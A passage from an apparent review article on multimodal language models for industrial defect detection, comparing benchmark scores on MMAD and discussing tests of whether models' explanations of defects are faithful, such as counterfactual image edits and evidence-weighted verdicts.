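| InspectorGPT, August 2026 | 82.4 | 73.9 |
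| Anomaly-LR, September 2026 | 87.1 | 75.4 |
| EVAD, November 2026 | 81.4 | 78.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, November 2026 | 81.2 | 83.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, November 2026 | 78.7 | 83.4 |
| GPT-5.5, November 2026 | 75.8 | 70.0 |

Anomaly-LR has the highest average and slightly exceeds the human experts. But like InspectorGPT, it was trained on about a fifth of MMAD and tested on the rest. Ordinary training on the same questions raised the starting model's score from 71.1% to 87.0%, and the new internal step added only 0.1 points. Most of the lead therefore seems to come from training on this kind of question. A version trained on other pictures did generalise. It averaged 82.2% at judging whether there was a defect in six further collections, compared with 60.8% for the starting model.

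Gemini 2.5 Flash scores highest in this table on whether there is a defect, but still below ordinary people. GPT-5.5 and the Gemini 2.5 models are no longer the newest, and stronger general models may well do better. Differences of a few points between papers mean little, since Qwen3-VL-8B scored 68.7% on this question in one paper and 73.1% in another. *ADClaw* (2026) reports an average of 77.7% for the small model GPT-5-mini, which is higher than GPT-5.5's average, but only 64.1% on whether there is a defect.

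### Better descriptions, worse verdicts

Training a model to explain defects can make it worse at detecting them. InspectorGPT's developers compared two inspection models from other teams, OmniAD and JUDO, with the general model both were built on. OmniAD and JUDO scored 3 and 20 percentage points higher at describing defects, but their accuracy at detecting whether there was a defect was 68.8% and 64.5%, compared with 70.5% for the general model. Jiang, Guo and colleagues report a similar trade-off for Qwen3-VL. When it wrote out its reasoning first, its score for describing defects rose from 68.2% to 75.3%, but its detection accuracy fell from 68.7% to 56.3%.

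*CAVE* (2025) separates the two abilities in another way. The researchers told models what was odd about a picture of an everyday scene and asked why it was odd. According to an automatic judge, GPT-4o explained 91% of the oddities it had spotted itself and 85% of those it had missed, so a model evidently doesn't have to notice an anomaly to explain it well.

The main difficulty with explanations in words is that they can be plausible without being faithful. A language model writes its answer piece by piece, fitting each piece to the text so far. Once it has written "defective", it can add a fitting reason whether or not anything in the picture led to the verdict. Asking for the reason first doesn't guarantee faithfulness either, because the model may write a reason and then answer on other grounds.

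Xu, Lo and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Zero-Shot Anomaly Detection and Reasoning with Multimodal Large Language Models*, describe Anomaly-OneVision, a system that combines a detector with a language model. The detector compares every patch of the picture with learned patterns for "normal" and "abnormal". The system passes the most suspicious patches to the language model and indicates how suspicious they are. On 761 flawless and 1,000 defective products, its accuracy was 79%, compared with 70% for GPT-4o.

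GPT-4, as the judge, nevertheless scored GPT-4o's descriptions of the defects higher (4.84 against 4.26). It compared them with reference descriptions that GPT-4o had helped to write and people had corrected, which may have favoured GPT-4o. In one of the paper's examples, a piece of macaroni has a yellowish spot. GPT-4o correctly reported an anomaly but explained it by saying that the pieces were cut in half. An inspector who checked the ends of the macaroni would find nothing wrong and might clear it, just as people overlooked faulty chocolate when the box marked an intact bar.

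### Checking the description against the known defect

If researchers know where a defect is, they can ask the model to draw a box around it, as Jiang, Guo and colleagues did with MMAD's pictures. They measured overlap by dividing the area shared by the model's boxes and the correct boxes by the total area the boxes cover together. If a box of 100 pixels covers half of a correct box of the same size, the overlap is 50 / 150, or 33%.

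Seed1.5-VL, the best general model in this test, had an average overlap of 16.6%. AD-Copilot averaged 25.3%, and its overlap reached 50% for only 21% of the pictures. When the question offered descriptions such as "top left", AD-Copilot chose the correct location 76.4% of the time, so its multiple-choice score greatly overstates how precisely it can locate a defect. *MMR-AD* (2026), which introduces a larger collection, also finds that general models fall far short of practical standards, especially at locating defects.

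Drawing boxes is useful in training too. When AD-Copilot was trained without a reward for accurate boxes, its accuracy in judging whether there was a defect fell from 74.0% to 65.9%. During InspectorGPT's training, a correct answer earned nothing if the model reported a defect without a box or drew a box on a flawless product. The box could still be in the wrong place, so a separate reward depended on how well it overlapped the actual defect.

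The accuracy of the box doesn't establish whether the explanation is faithful, because the model may have detected the defect but drawn the box badly, or drawn the box correctly but based its verdict on something else.

The same limit applies to explanations of measurements over time. In *Tiny but Trusted* (2026), six volunteers rated descriptions of anomalies in plotted data. They knew when each anomaly had occurred but not which model had written each description. They rated a specially trained model's descriptions as better supported by the plot and less prone to invented details than those of the model it was based on. These ratings measure whether a description is correct, although the paper calls this faithfulness. Correct descriptions are still useful, since language models rarely named an affected measurement in the data-storage experiment.

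### Changing the feature that the explanation cites

A more direct test changes whatever the model gave as its reason and asks again. Ding, Vasa and Ramadwar (2025), in *Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing for Faithfulness in Vision-Language Model Explanations*, introduced this method with 120 examples. Ding, Ramadwar and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing*, extended it to 300 pairs of pictures and questions about everyday scenes, driving and spatial relations. The test works as follows:

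1. The model answers a question about a picture and explains its answer.
2. A second language model lists the visible features that the explanation cites.
3. An image editor changes one of them, and a program checks that the rest of the picture stayed mostly the same.
4. The first model answers and explains again, and a language model judges whether the new answer and the new explanation fit the edited picture.

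In one example, a model identified a racket by its strings. The researchers replaced the strings with a solid surface, like that of a table-tennis bat, but the model gave the same answer and still cited the strings.

A model can pass without changing its answer. If it recognises a car by its headlights, tyres and windscreen, it should still recognise the car when the headlights are removed, but its explanation should no longer mention them. A model passes only if both the answer and the explanation fit the edited picture. The six models passed between 44% and 60% of the time, and Gemini 2.5 Flash did best. Its result ranged from 53% to 61% depending on which editor and which judge the researchers used.

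These rates don't carry over to ordinary use, because the researchers picked pictures and questions that were sensitive to such edits. Ding, Ramadwar and colleagues treat a failure as evidence of unfaithfulness but a pass only as a sign that this test found no problem. A failure is still ambiguous, because the model may not have detected the edit. This ambiguity hardly matters to someone relying on the explanation, since a description of strings that aren't there is useless either way.

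The test used no factory pictures, though it would suit them well. One could paint out the yellow spot on the macaroni and check whether the model still reports it, or restore the "cut" ends and check whether GPT-4o changes its answer.

Changing the text instead of the picture can also reveal what a verdict depends on. *MM-SystemOneBias* (2026) tested three models on an MVTec photograph of a bottle with a chipped rim, and all three correctly reported a defect. When the researchers added a sentence denying the chip, two of the models changed their answer, and one of those two lowered its probability of a defect from 98.8% to 10.7%. This is only one picture, but it suggests a risk for factories that give a model inspection notes with the photograph. The model might repeat a mistake from the notes and present it as a finding from the photograph.

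*SPD-Faith Bench* (2026) uses attention maps, which show how strongly a model draws on each part of a picture, to study how models explain the differences between two pictures. Sometimes the map hardly covered the place that differed, and the model guessed. In other cases the map covered that place, but the model wrote a plausible account that contradicted what was there. Attention maps can misrepresent what a model relies on, so this evidence is weaker than the result of an edit.

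### Making the verdict depend on the evidence

EVAD collects its evidence before the final verdict. The model first judges the whole picture and then examines close-ups of suspicious parts. For each close-up it writes down what it sees and gives three ratings between 0 and 1, for how clear the view is (V), how strongly it suggests a defect (A) and how strongly it suggests a normal product (N). The weight of the evidence is

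Δ = V × (A − N).

A clear view (0.8) with strong signs of a defect (0.9) and few of normality (0.1) scores 0.64. A blurred view (0.3) with the same signs scores 0.24, below the threshold of 0.4, so EVAD ignores it. The model then re-evaluates its first verdict using up to three close-ups.

On the MVTec pictures, this corrected 38 missed defects and 17 false alarms, but added five missed defects and nine false alarms. Without the evidence in favour of normality, EVAD corrected only eight false alarms. On another of MMAD's four collections, accuracy in judging whether there was a defect fell from 82.4% to 80.8%.

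An inspector could look at the same close-ups and check each remark, which is harder with a single paragraph about the whole product. But the model also receives the full picture and its own first verdict, so the close-ups may not have determined its final answer. When the researchers replaced the selected close-ups with random ones from the same search, average accuracy over three types of question fell only from 75.5% to 74.5%. An inspector would see the selected close-ups as the reason for the verdict, but others worked almost as well, perhaps because many of the close-ups showed the same part of the product.
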